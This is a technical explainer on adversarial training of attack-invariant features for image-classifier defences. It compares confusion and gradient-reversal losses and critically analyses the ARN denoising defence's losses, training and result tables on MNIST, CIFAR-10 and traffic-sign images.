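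These derivations are for an encoder that maximises the discriminator's loss. The confusion loss needs one more step. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution over the $K$ types. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = \log K + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \bar p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, D(z))\big].$$

This can never be less than $\log K$. Reaching that value against a poor discriminator means little, since one that outputs $1/K$ for every input gives $\log K$ whatever the features contain. Against the best discriminator, substituting $D(z) = P(z)$ gives

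$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_k).$$

Each term in the sum is zero only if $p_k$ equals the average, so the loss reaches $\log K$ only when all $K$ feature distributions are the same, meaning that the features are invariant to attack type.

To illustrate both formulas, suppose a single yes-or-no feature equals 1 for 90% of PGD images and 10% of CW images. The best discriminator gives PGD a probability of 0.9 when the feature is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. Its loss is 0.325, so the feature carries $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats of information about the attack type. The encoder's loss is 1.204. If the encoder changes the feature so that it equals 1 equally often under both attacks, both losses become $\log 2$, or 0.693.

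The attack types may not be equally common. If two thirds of the images come from PGD, the best discriminator outputs (0.67, 0.33) for features that reveal nothing about the attack type, and the lowest possible confusion loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. The ideal encoder still makes the distributions coincide, but a discriminator accuracy of 67% is then no better than always guessing PGD.

### Confusion target against gradient reversal

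Ganin and colleagues gave the encoder the loss $-\mathcal{L}_D$, so its loss falls by exactly as much as the discriminator's rises. They implemented this with a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced. The layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator, where it passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, with $\lambda > 0$. One backward pass can then train both networks. Against the best discriminator, the encoder's loss is $I(T;Z) - \log K$, so gradient reversal minimises the mutual information directly. It has the same ideal solution as the confusion target, but the two losses train the encoder differently.

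The two losses produce different gradients at the discriminator's logits. For cross-entropy, this gradient is the prediction minus the target. If there are two attack types, the first is the true one, and the discriminator predicts (0.9, 0.1), then the confusion target gives $(0.9, 0.1) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.4, -0.4)$. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient, which gives $(1, 0) - (0.9, 0.1) = (0.1, -0.1)$. Training moves against the gradient, so both losses lower the logit of the true type, but the confusion target does so four times as strongly.

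Now suppose the encoder has fooled the discriminator, which predicts $(0.1, 0.9)$. The confusion target gives $(-0.4, 0.4)$ and pulls the prediction back towards $(0.5, 0.5)$, whereas gradient reversal gives $(0.9, -0.9)$ and keeps pushing it towards a confidently wrong answer. A prediction that is consistently wrong still reveals the type. If the discriminator always labels PGD images as CW and CW images as PGD, swapping the two labels recovers the type.

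The table extends the example by showing the gradient at the logit of the true type, where a positive number means that training lowers the logit. It includes two losses besides the confusion target and gradient reversal. Inverted labels, the usual choice for GANs, train the encoder as though the wrong type were correct. The entropy loss of Roy and Boddeti is $\mathrm{KL}(D(z) \,\|\, u)$, which is the confusion loss with its two distributions swapped.

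| Probability given to the true type | Confusion target | Gradient reversal | Inverted labels | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder the weakest gradient when the discriminator is nearly always right, which is when the encoder most needs to change. Inverted labels give a strong gradient in that case, but they still push the discriminator's prediction past one half. The confusion target and the entropy loss both stop pushing at one half, although the entropy loss's gradient also shrinks when the discriminator is very confident. Under gradient reversal, PGD images push the prediction one way and CW images push it the other, and these pushes cancel at one half only if the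 two attacks' features have the same distribution.

Gradient reversal makes the game zero-sum, meaning the players' losses always add up to zero. The game can then be written as a single problem in which one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises. The confusion version cannot be written this way because both players' losses can fall at once. For example, if the discriminator gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the other class 0.9, its loss is 2.30 and the encoder's is 1.20. If the prediction moves to (0.5, 0.5), both losses fall to 0.69. Tzeng and Hoffman's 2015 paper describes the two losses as directly opposed, but this is true only while the discriminator is doing better than chance.

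The convergence proof in *Generative Adversarial Nets* does not carry over to the confusion game. In the zero-sum game, a small encoder step against the best discriminator is also a small step down the mutual information. In the confusion game, the discriminator's response can change the encoder's loss in a way that the step did not account for. The proof was of limited practical use anyway, because it lets the distributions change freely. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out that the result does not apply when training adjusts the weights of neural networks.

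Experiments have not settled which loss is better. Roy and Boddeti compared their entropy loss with the zero-sum game of Xie and colleagues on photographs of 38 people under five directions of lighting, aiming to keep identity and hide the lighting. Identity accuracy was 89% for both. A new classifier trained on the finished features recovered the lighting 57% of the time after the zero-sum game and 40% of the time after the entropy loss. That favours a loss that stops at one half, but guessing would score about 20%, so neither method came close to invariance. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the uniform target with gradient reversal in agents facing new domains. Agents trained with gradient reversal earned slightly higher rewards with slightly less variation between runs, and the method needed one backward pass instead of two. In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised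 Domain Adaptation* (2018), replacing gradient reversal with alternating updates and inverted labels made some early experiments more stable, but the paper still recommends trying both. None of these studies hid attack types, so the argument for the confusion target in this setting is mainly based on the gradients.

### A constant encoder wins the game

If an encoder outputs the same features for every image, such as all zeros, the $K$ distributions coincide. No discriminator can then do better than guessing, and $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ reaches its minimum. But the features are useless because they no longer show what the image contains. The game alone does not prevent this, since neither of its losses depends on the image's content.

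A second loss must therefore preserve content. Ganin and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, train a classifier on the features and penalise its errors on the task. Zhou and colleagues instead train a decoder to rebuild the clean image. In either case the encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{content} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{att},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a leak of the attack type costs compared with a loss of content. Comparing an encoder $E$ with a constant one shows what happens if the weight is too large. Against the best discriminator, the constant encoder has the lower total loss whenever

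$$\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{att}(E) - \log K\big) > \mathcal{L}_{content}(\text{constant}) - \mathcal{L}_{content}(E).$$

The left side is the penalty for the remaining leak, and the right side is the value of the content. For the yes-or-no feature above, $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ exceeds $\log 2$ by 0.51. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, which may be too small to make the encoder remove the leak. At a weight of 100, the penalty is 51, and discarding the whole image might give a lower total loss. An encoder is more likely to discard some of the content, such as fine texture, than all of it.

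Published weights differ widely. Tzeng and Hoffman's team used 0.01, Xie and colleagues used between 1 and 8 depending on the task, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for MNIST but 100 for CIFAR-10. The weights are not directly comparable because the content losses have different scales. Zhou and colleagues define their reconstruction error as a sum over all pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so using the average instead would make the same weight count 3,072 times as much. Readers therefore need the exact form of the content loss to judge how strongly training pushed the encoder to hide the attack type.

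Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the hidden attribute is independent of the task, as lighting is independent of a person's identity, an encoder with enough capacity can fully satisfy both losses, and the weight does not affect the ideal solution. If the two are related, as age and credit rating may be, hiding the attribute makes the task prediction worse, and the weight determines the trade-off. Attack type is independent of the task if the defender applies every attack to every training image, because each attack type then appears with the same images. Keeping only the successful attacks can break this independence. If a weak attack fools the classifier mostly on images of cats and a strong one fools it on everything, an image's content helps predict the attack type, and a perfectly invariant encoder would have to hide some of the difference between cats and other things.

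### When training goes wrong

The analysis of the optimum assumes the best possible discriminator for the current encoder. In practice, the discriminator is always somewhat out of date because the encoder keeps changing.

If the discriminator lags far behind, its loss overstates the encoder's success. Any discriminator's loss is at least as large as that of the best one, so

$$I(T;Z) \geq \log K - \mathcal{L}_D.$$

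With four attack types and a discriminator loss of 1.20, the features carry at least 0.19 nats of information about the type, and possibly much more. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that when a GAN's discriminator falls short of its optimum, the other network lowers only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the divergence itself need not fall. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) uses a related lower bound to train features that share as much information as possible with another variable. Raising the bound guarantees a minimum amount of shared information, but an encoder trained to hide information needs an upper bound, which the discriminator does not provide.

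When the discriminator lags behind the encoder, training can also reward changes that don't hide the attack type. For example, if the encoder adds a constant to every feature, the discriminator's predictions may fail because it learned where PGD features lay before the shift. The attack type is still as easy to identify as before, because a new discriminator could learn to undo the shift. The same is true of any reversible change to the features.

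One remedy is to train the discriminator more often. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues allow any number of discriminator steps for each generator step, but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. They warn that a generator trained too long against an old discriminator may produce the same few images from many different inputs. Erraqabi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found one step enough in *A3T*, where they trained a classifier on MNIST so that its features would not show whether a digit had been attacked. Their network was small and their discriminator only had to tell attacked digits from clean ones, so the result is weak evidence about larger encoders and more attack types.

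Training can also stall when the discriminator is too good. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, note that under gradient reversal the discriminator often converges early in training, and the encoder's gradient then vanishes. In the top row of the table, where the true type has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, for any number of domains, the gradient reaching the encoder shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches perfect separation. The paper's remedy, environment label smoothing, replaces the one-hot labels with softer ones so that the discriminator never becomes completely certain. The confusion target avoids part of the problem, since its gradient at the logits is 0.49 at the same probability. But that gradient still has to pass through the discriminator,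 and little of it reaches the encoder if the logits barely change when the features do.

Alternating updates let the researcher control the balance between the encoder and the discriminator, for instance by giving the discriminator fewer training steps. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but chose gradient reversal because updating all the networks together keeps their training synchronized.

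The encoder and the discriminator may never converge, even when they are well matched. The 2017 paper by Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues describes how inverted labels cause oscillation when the features of both domains can change. Once the encoder reaches its optimum, the discriminator can flip its predictions, and the encoder then has to reverse what it has just learned. The paper gives this as the reason for the uniform target. Roy and Boddeti compared the zero-sum game with the entropy loss in an example small enough to plot, in which the encoder, the discriminator and a task classifier had one weight each. With the task classifier's weight held at zero, the other two weights circled the solution without reaching it in the zero-sum game, but converged to it under the entropy loss. Every input was the same, so there was no information to hide, and the example tested only how the weights moved.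 With a different form of discriminator, both versions converged.

A single image can also disrupt training. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on synthetic speech, notes that gradient reversal can become unstable when an unusual example produces a very large gradient. The usual fix is to cap the gradient's size. Training against an attack discriminator may be especially prone to this instability, because a patch attack or an attack with a large perturbation budget can produce features far from all the others.

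These difficulties persist. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) still includes gradient reversal among current methods for handling changes in the data, but some recent work avoids the alternating game altogether. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) wanted image features from which nobody could reconstruct the original picture. They trained a small network to alter the features so that a reconstruction model would fail, and froze the reconstruction model to avoid the instability of training both. They added a second loss to preserve performance on the task because, as they point out, the privacy loss alone does not determine what to keep.

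Freezing the attack discriminator gives the encoder a steady gradient but makes the lagging-discriminator problem as severe as possible. The encoder could learn to fool that one network while leaving the attack type easy for any other to identify. Athanasiou and colleagues address this after training by fitting a new reconstruction model to the finished features and judging the defence by how well that model performs. The same check works for attack types if a new discriminator is trained from scratch on the frozen encoder's features and tested on whether it identifies the type better than chance. This is worth doing even when the encoder and original discriminator were trained together.

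## The adversarial noise removing network and its results

Zhou and colleagues built the game into a pre-processing defence, the adversarial noise removing network (ARN). Its encoder $E$ turns an image into features, its decoder $G$ builds a new image from those features, and an ordinary classifier, left unchanged, labels the new image. The defence processes every image this way because it does not detect which ones have been attacked.

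Two more networks, the attack discriminator $D_A$ and an image discriminator $D_I$, are used only in training. $D_I$ estimates whether an image is an untouched original or was produced by the decoder.

### The losses

The encoder and the decoder minimise different totals:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{att} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{nor} + \mathcal{L}_{mse}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \theta\,\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{mse}.$$

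Here $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ is the confusion loss, $\mathcal{L}_{nor}$ keeps the features close to a Gaussian distribution, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls when $D_I$ mistakes a restored image for an original. The two totals share only the reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{mse} = \sum_{k} \lVert X - G(E(\tilde X_k)) \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ stands for the clean images and $\tilde X_k$ for the same images after the $k$-th attack.

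The reconstruction error preserves content and stops the encoder from learning constant features. None of these losses uses class labels, so ARN does not depend on any particular classifier. The drawback is that every pixel counts equally, whether or not it helps to tell a cat from a dog.

There is evidence against training denoisers on pixel differences. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) introduced HGD, a denoiser trained on differences in the classifier's high-level outputs. It resisted attacks better than a denoiser trained on pixel differences, whose small remaining errors grew as they passed through the classifier's layers. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) likewise replaces pixel losses with a distance between the features behind the classifier's prediction. Zhou and colleagues themselves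 suggest using the classifier's predictions in future versions of ARN.

Squared error also produces blur. Suppose the features fit two possible originals equally well, and an edge lies one pixel further left in one than in the other. The average of the two has the lowest expected error, but its edge is blurred. The image discriminator counteracts this because it can easily recognise a blurred image as the decoder's output.

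The paper prints the image discriminator's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{D_I} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\log D_I(G(E(\tilde X_k))) + \log(1 - D_I(X))\big],$$

which has no minimum. A discriminator whose output approaches 0 for every image, original or restored, would lower this loss without limit and learn nothing. The usual GAN loss, $-\log D_I(X) - \log(1 - D_I(G(E(\tilde X_k))))$, avoids the problem, and a working implementation presumably uses it.

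The weights are $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\theta = 0.1$ on MNIST, and a thousand times larger on CIFAR-10 and on LISA, a collection of photographs of US traffic signs. The yes-or-no feature from the previous section raised the confusion loss for two attack types 0.51 above its minimum. On MNIST, that leak adds 0.051 to the encoder's loss, as much as getting one pixel wrong by 0.16 in each of the two restored versions of a digit. On CIFAR-10 it adds 51, as much as getting every pixel value wrong by about 23/255, nearly three times the attacks' budget of 8/255. Taken literally, the formulas make the encoder give up almost no restoration accuracy to hide the attack type on MNIST, but a great deal on CIFAR-10.

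### One training step

The attacked images exist before training begins. In the code that Zhou and colleagues published, one script attacks the classifier and saves the results, and a separate script trains ARN on clean images and two types of attacked ones. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of clean images and their attacked versions, for example a handwritten 7 together with the same 7 after targeted PGD and after untargeted PGD.
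2. Pass the attacked images through the encoder. Let $D_A$ predict the attack type from the features, and compute its cross-entropy loss, the confusion loss and the Gaussian penalty.
3. Pass the features through the decoder. Compare each restored 7 with the clean 7 to get $\mathcal{L}_{mse}$, and let $D_I$ judge restored and clean images to get $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{D_I}$.
4. Update the encoder to lower $\mathcal{L}_E$ and the decoder to lower $\mathcal{L}_G$.
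5. Update $D_A$ and $D_I$ to lower their own losses.

All four networks use a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and the steps repeat until the encoder and decoder converge. The image discriminator affects only the decoder, since $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ does not appear in the encoder's total loss. The attack discriminator affects the decoder only indirectly, by changing the features the decoder receives.

The attacked images stay the same throughout training, even though the encoder and decoder change, so ARN is never trained on attacks aimed at itself. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), another paper with the same first author, identifies such fixed training images as a likely reason why cleaning networks fail against adaptive attacks.

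### The Gaussian penalty

The attack discriminator compares only the attacks in the training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the noise from PGD and from AutoAttack looks similar, while spatial transformation leaves something quite different, so features aligned across the first two might not suit the third. They therefore push the features of every training attack towards one fixed distribution, the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, in which the features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1:

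$$\mathcal{L}_{nor} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_k \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

$P_k$ is the distribution of the features under attack $k$. The paper calls this quantity a Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that divergence compares each distribution with their shared mixture $\bar P$, which Zhou and colleagues replaced with the Gaussian. What remains is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences from a fixed target. The two quantities are related by

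$$\mathcal{L}_{nor} = \mathrm{JSD}(P_1, \dots, P_K) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar P \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

When the attack types are equally common, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals $I(T;Z)$, the information the features carry about the attack type. The other term measures how far the mixture of all the features is from the Gaussian. Neither term can be negative, so $\mathcal{L}_{nor}$ is an upper bound on the information about the attack type. The attack discriminator cannot provide such a bound. If training drove $\mathcal{L}_{nor}$ to zero, every $P_k$ would equal the same Gaussian, and the features would be invariant to attack type without an attack discriminator.

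If a single feature has variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 under PGD and −0.5 under CW, the penalty is 0.125. About 0.11 of this is information about the attack type, and about 0.01 is the mixture's distance from the Gaussian. Adding 3 to the feature under both attacks raises the penalty to 4.6 without changing the information about the type. The features therefore don't necessarily reveal the attack when the penalty is large, though a very small penalty would show that they hide it.

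That guarantee requires an accurate estimate of the divergence, which is hard to get for many features at once. An estimate based only on means and variances would miss any other difference between the attacks. The distribution in the formula covers all the images under one attack together, so different images can occupy different parts of the Gaussian and still be recoverable. A variational autoencoder, one of the models that inspired the penalty, instead gives each image its own distribution of features and pulls each one towards the Gaussian. Reducing that version of the penalty to zero would give every image the same distribution, so the decoder could not tell them apart.

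The penalty does not ensure that an unseen attack produces Gaussian features. It plausibly has a more modest benefit, because a decoder trained on one compact region of feature space with few gaps may still produce a sensible image when an unfamiliar attack moves the features a little.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST the classifier was LeNet-5, a small network, and the default $L_\infty$ budget was 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the classifier was the much deeper ResNet-110, and the budget was 8/255 (0.031). The tests compare ARN with four other defences. Two change the classifier: adversarial training with PGD, and DOA, which trains on images partly covered by adversarial stickers. The other two, HGD and APE-G, put a cleaning network in front of the classifier. APE-G comes from *APE-GAN* (2017), which trained its cleaner as the generator of a GAN.

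The cleaning networks in the tables were trained on targeted and untargeted PGD, which differ only in the loss that the attack optimizes. The tables give the percentage of images misclassified, so lower is better. All attacks are untargeted unless marked otherwise.

MNIST:

| Attack | No defence | PGD training | DOA | APE-G | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 1.19 | 6.27 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
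| PGD (seen) | 100 | 9.63 | 65.23 | 8.76 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| PGD, targeted (seen) | 100 | 8.38 | 38.84 | 3.20 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| CW | 100 | 6.42 | 11.48 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| DDN | 100 | 5.91 | 10.53 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 12.60 | 68.49 | 12.40 | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| JSMA, targeted | 100 | 28.59 | 19.81 | 36.49 | 50.62 | 16.75 |
| PGD, budget 0.4 | 100 | 54.34 | 86.76 | 34.86 | 75.79 | 15.27 |
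| AutoAttack, budget 0.4 | 100 | 60.06 | 92.51 | 46.72 | 90.34 | 26.84 |
| STA | 100 | 21.55 | 13.54 | 16.57 | 21.32 | 9.08 |
| STA, targeted | 100 | 31.49 | 19.24 | 21.40 | 36.41 | 13.73 |
| FWA | 98.56 | 42.41 | 23.29 | 33.95 | 50.43 | 25.79 |
| FWA, budget 0.4 | 99.91 | 61.55 | 40.16 | 51.81 | 71.12 | 43.76 |

CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | PGD training | DOA | APE-G | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
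| None | 7.67 | 12.86 | 9.82 | 23.08 | 10.41 | 8.21 |
| PGD (seen) | 100 | 51.02 | 89.03 | 44.38 | 39.44 | 38.66 |
| PGD, targeted (seen) | 100 | 49.68 | 73.96 | 39.09 | 23.03 | 20.43 |
| CW | 100 | 50.17 | 24.11 | 23.18 | 13.26 | 11.47 |
| DDN | 99.99 | 49.19 | 49.29 | 32.39 | 16.02 | 14.64 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 53.66 | 97.52 | 60.09 | 42.34 | 38.94 |
| JSMA, targeted | 100 | 44.59 | 23.26 | 39.10 | 38.65 | 35.49 |
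| PGD, budget 0.05 | 100 | 59.09 | 96.83 | 79.34 | 57.97 | 49.45 |
| AutoAttack, budget 0.05 | 100 | 61.65 | 97.75 | 87.16 | 58.41 | 52.64 |
| STA | 100 | 44.86 | 38.33 | 47.19 | 42.89 | 36.81 |
| STA, targeted | 100 | 44.60 | 28.02 | 36.46 | 31.97 | 23.62 |
| FWA | 99.83 | 40.32 | 49.69 | 42.79 | 37.67 | 24.17 |
| FWA, budget 0.05 | 99.98 | 49.37 | 62.00 | 50.53 | 43.41 | 31.89 |

On the PGD attacks used in training, ARN has little or no advantage over HGD. The gap under untargeted PGD on MNIST is 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.78 points, which a second training run might reverse. ARN's lead is much larger on attacks that differ from the two used in training. Increasing the PGD budget on MNIST from 0.3 to 0.4 raises HGD's error from 1.89% to 75.79%, but ARN's only to 15.27%. ARN's error is also a third of HGD's under JSMA on MNIST, and well under half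 of HGD's under spatial transformation.

Some of the unseen attacks are closer to the training attacks than others. PGD with a larger budget differs from a training attack only in its budget, and AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD, which may be why ARN's errors under AutoAttack and PGD on CIFAR-10 differ by only 0.28 points. JSMA, STA and FWA are more demanding tests. DOA has a lower error than ARN under JSMA on CIFAR-10, 23.26% against 35.49%, and under FWA on MNIST. Its result on JSMA makes sense, because JSMA changes a few pixels heavily, which is closer to a sticker than to the faint, widespread noise of PGD.

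The comparison with adversarial training probably favours ARN. ARN faced oblivious attacks, which were made against the unprotected classifier, while the adversarially trained network seems to have faced attacks aimed at itself. Its error rates under PGD, 9.63% on MNIST and 51.02% on CIFAR-10, are close to the 10.7% and 54.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured when they attacked such networks directly. Direct attacks are much harder to resist, and ARN's own error on MNIST rose above 58% once the attacker could compute gradients through the cleaner. The comparison with HGD and APE-G is fairer, since both are cleaners that faced attacks on the same unprotected classifier.

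Zhou and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed the accuracy under the worst single attack. At the default budgets on MNIST, this upper bound is 74.2% for ARN (under FWA), 63.5% for APE-G, 57.6% for PGD training, 49.4% for HGD and 31.5% for DOA. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for ARN and HGD are closer, at 61.1% and 57.1%. The true union accuracies may be well below these bounds.

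### Do more varied training attacks help?

Zhou and colleagues also trained ARN on DDN and untargeted PGD, which use different algorithms and different norms. This version did worse than the original on both datasets against all nine test attacks that neither training pair contained, counting larger budgets separately. Under FWA on CIFAR-10, for instance, its error was 27.10%, compared with 24.17% for the original. This is unexpected if the defence generalises because the encoder discards whatever distinguishes the training attacks, since attacks that differ more should then make better training data.

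This result does not refute the idea, because changing the pair of attacks also changes the images that the decoder learns to clean. The likelier cause is that DDN's images contain very little noise. APE-G, which has no attack discriminator, also did worse in all eighteen comparisons when it trained on the same pair. But the result means that ARN's success with two versions of PGD is poor evidence for the value of hiding the attack type. The discriminator only had to tell targeted from untargeted PGD, possibly from the wrong class alone, and it is hard to see why hiding that difference would protect against JSMA.

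Training on untargeted PGD and untargeted spatial transformation gave more encouraging results. On MNIST, error fell from 9.08% to 6.52% under STA, from 13.73% to 7.94% under its targeted version, and from 25.79% to 16.32% under FWA, which the training data still did not include. However, error under PGD roughly doubled, though it remained low, rising from 1.85% to 3.66% for the untargeted version and from 1.29% to 2.51% for the targeted one. Here too, the training images changed along with the attack types, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the attack discriminator.

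Zhou and colleagues advise choosing training attacks that roughly cover the attacks a defender expects, and retraining when new ones appear. They add that one strong attack, such as PGD, may be ideal if the expected attacks are all similar. With a single attack type, however, the attack discriminator has only one class, so its softmax always outputs 1. The confusion target is also 1, so $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ is always 0. ARN would then be an ordinary denoiser with a Gaussian penalty and an image discriminator.

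### Traffic signs

The LISA experiment tested stickers that an attacker could put on a real road sign. Zhou and colleagues selected 16 types of sign with good-quality pictures, which gave 3,509 training images and 1,148 test images. They classified the images with a small network of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They used RP2 to make four sticker patterns and trained ARN on two of them, so both "attack types" here came from one algorithm. The table gives error rates in percent, with the dimensions of DOA's training stickers in brackets.

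| Sticker | No defence | PGD training | APE-G | DOA (9 × 5) | DOA (7 × 7) | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 3.16 | 3.43 | 2.59 | 5.17 | 2.31 |
| Pattern 1 (seen) | 55.46 | 50.29 | 8.33 | 18.39 | 16.95 | 5.46 |
| Pattern 2 (seen) | 62.07 | 43.68 | 5.43 | 6.90 | 11.49 | 3.74 |
| Pattern 3 (unseen) | 61.21 | 56.03 | 21.56 | 25.86 | 19.83 | 6.90 |
| Pattern 4 (unseen) | 56.03 | 33.62 | 24.71 | 8.91 | 10.06 | 6.03 |

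APE-G did nearly as well as ARN on the two patterns used in training, but its error rose to more than 20% on the other two, while ARN's stayed below 7%. This is the paper's clearest example of ARN working on something new where another cleaner fails. However, the new stickers came from the same method as those used in training, and the comparison omits HGD. ARN also raised the error on signs without stickers from 0.86% to 2.31%.

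### Removing one loss at a time

Zhou and colleagues retrained ARN on CIFAR-10 using the two PGD attacks, removing one loss each time to find out which parts matter. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, the loss from the image discriminator, lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the Gaussian penalty lowered it considerably under STA, the attack least like PGD. Removing the confusion loss made ARN much less accurate under AutoAttack, PGD with the larger budget, and STA.

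This result is the best evidence that training against the attack discriminator contributes to the defence, though it is less clear how. The experiment removed the confusion loss but kept the Gaussian penalty, which also pushes the attacks' feature distributions together, so it did not compare invariant features with unconstrained ones. The confusion loss also has a weight of 100 on CIFAR-10, so removing it lets the encoder concentrate on pixel accuracy, which could make the features noisier in ways unrelated to attack type. Measuring how much the features reveal about the attack, with and without the confusion loss, would distinguish these explanations.

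### Other classifiers

Because ARN returns an ordinary image, a defender can attach it to a classifier that wasn't used to train it. Zhou and colleagues put the ARN trained on attacks against ResNet-110 in front of a Wide ResNet, which has fewer but wider layers, and VGG-19, an older design. They then attacked each classifier directly.

| Attack | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
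| PGD | 38.66 | 33.38 | 36.15 |
| PGD, targeted | 20.43 | 23.73 | 24.20 |
| CW | 11.47 | 9.92 | 10.39 |
| DDN | 14.64 | 9.20 | 9.57 |
| AutoAttack | 38.94 | 36.94 | 37.59 |
| STA | 36.81 | 29.46 | 30.47 |
| STA, targeted | 23.62 | 22.28 | 21.46 |
| FWA | 24.17 | 24.23 | 23.31 |

These error rates, again in percent, are mostly lower on the new classifiers than on the original one. Without ARN, every attack fooled the new classifiers at least 94% of the time. The noise that ARN removes is evidently not specific to ResNet-110, which supports the decision to train on pixels instead of one classifier's outputs. However, the test includes no other defence. *APE-GAN* also reports that one cleaner works for several classifiers, so this kind of transfer isn't unique to ARN.

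### Whether a detector notices the restored images

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a detector would still classify restored images as attacked. The detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the data around an image spread in, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. This estimate tends to differ between attacked and clean images. They trained the detector to separate the two, then ran it on images that ARN had restored. It flagged 1.26% of them as attacked on MNIST and 8.48% on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues conclude that restored images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

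The detector had learned to recognise attacks, not traces left by the decoder, such as slight blur, so the test does not show that restored images are indistinguishable from natural ones. A detector trained on both might separate them easily. Passing the test also does not mean that a restored image will be classified correctly. ARN's output for untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 was still misclassified 38.66% of the time, so if the detector was run on those images, at least 30% of them were both misclassified and unflagged.

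### The missing test of invariance

None of the paper's experiments trains a new attack classifier on the finished encoder's features, which would directly test whether they hide the attack type. The detection test is the closest, but it uses restored images instead of features, and it separates clean images from attacked ones rather than one attack from another. The experimental results also omit the accuracy of ARN's own attack discriminator at the end of training. Zhou and colleagues' code instructions cover making the attacks, training ARN and passing its output to the classifier, but not checking the features.

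The invariance the method is named for is inferred from lower error rates. Testing it directly would only require training a small classifier to identify the attack from the frozen encoder's features, using the attacked images already on disk. With two training attacks, accuracy near 50% would be no better than chance and would support the claim, while accuracy of 90% would mean that ARN works for some other reason.

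### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have published a full replication of ARN, but two later papers include it as a baseline. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder on changing subsets of attacks and tests each update on an attack left out of the subset. *Invariance-powered Trustworthy Defense via Remove Then Restore* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) deletes the pixels that most affect the classifier's prediction and trains a network to fill them in. These two papers share two authors, and one author of the 2021 ARN paper also worked on the Meta Invariance Defense.

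Their figures for ARN on CIFAR-10 do not agree. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the 2021 error rates converted.

| Attack | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.79 | 61.82 | 91.79 |
| PGD | 61.34 | 61.34 | 61.34 |
| AutoAttack | 61.06 | 52.36 | 61.06 |
| CW | 88.53 | 60.17 | 88.53 |

A new experiment would be very unlikely to give identical results to two decimal places, so at least some of these numbers probably come from the 2021 paper. Fu and colleagues list their numbers under white-box attacks, although the matching numbers in the 2021 paper came from oblivious attacks. They also report ARN's accuracy under three attacks that the 2021 paper does not include, such as 65.12% under FGSM, so they may have run some tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues used a less accurate classifier, which got 83.99% of clean images right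 without any defence, compared with 92.33% in the 2021 paper. That may explain some of the lower figures in their column, but it makes the exact match under PGD even harder to explain.

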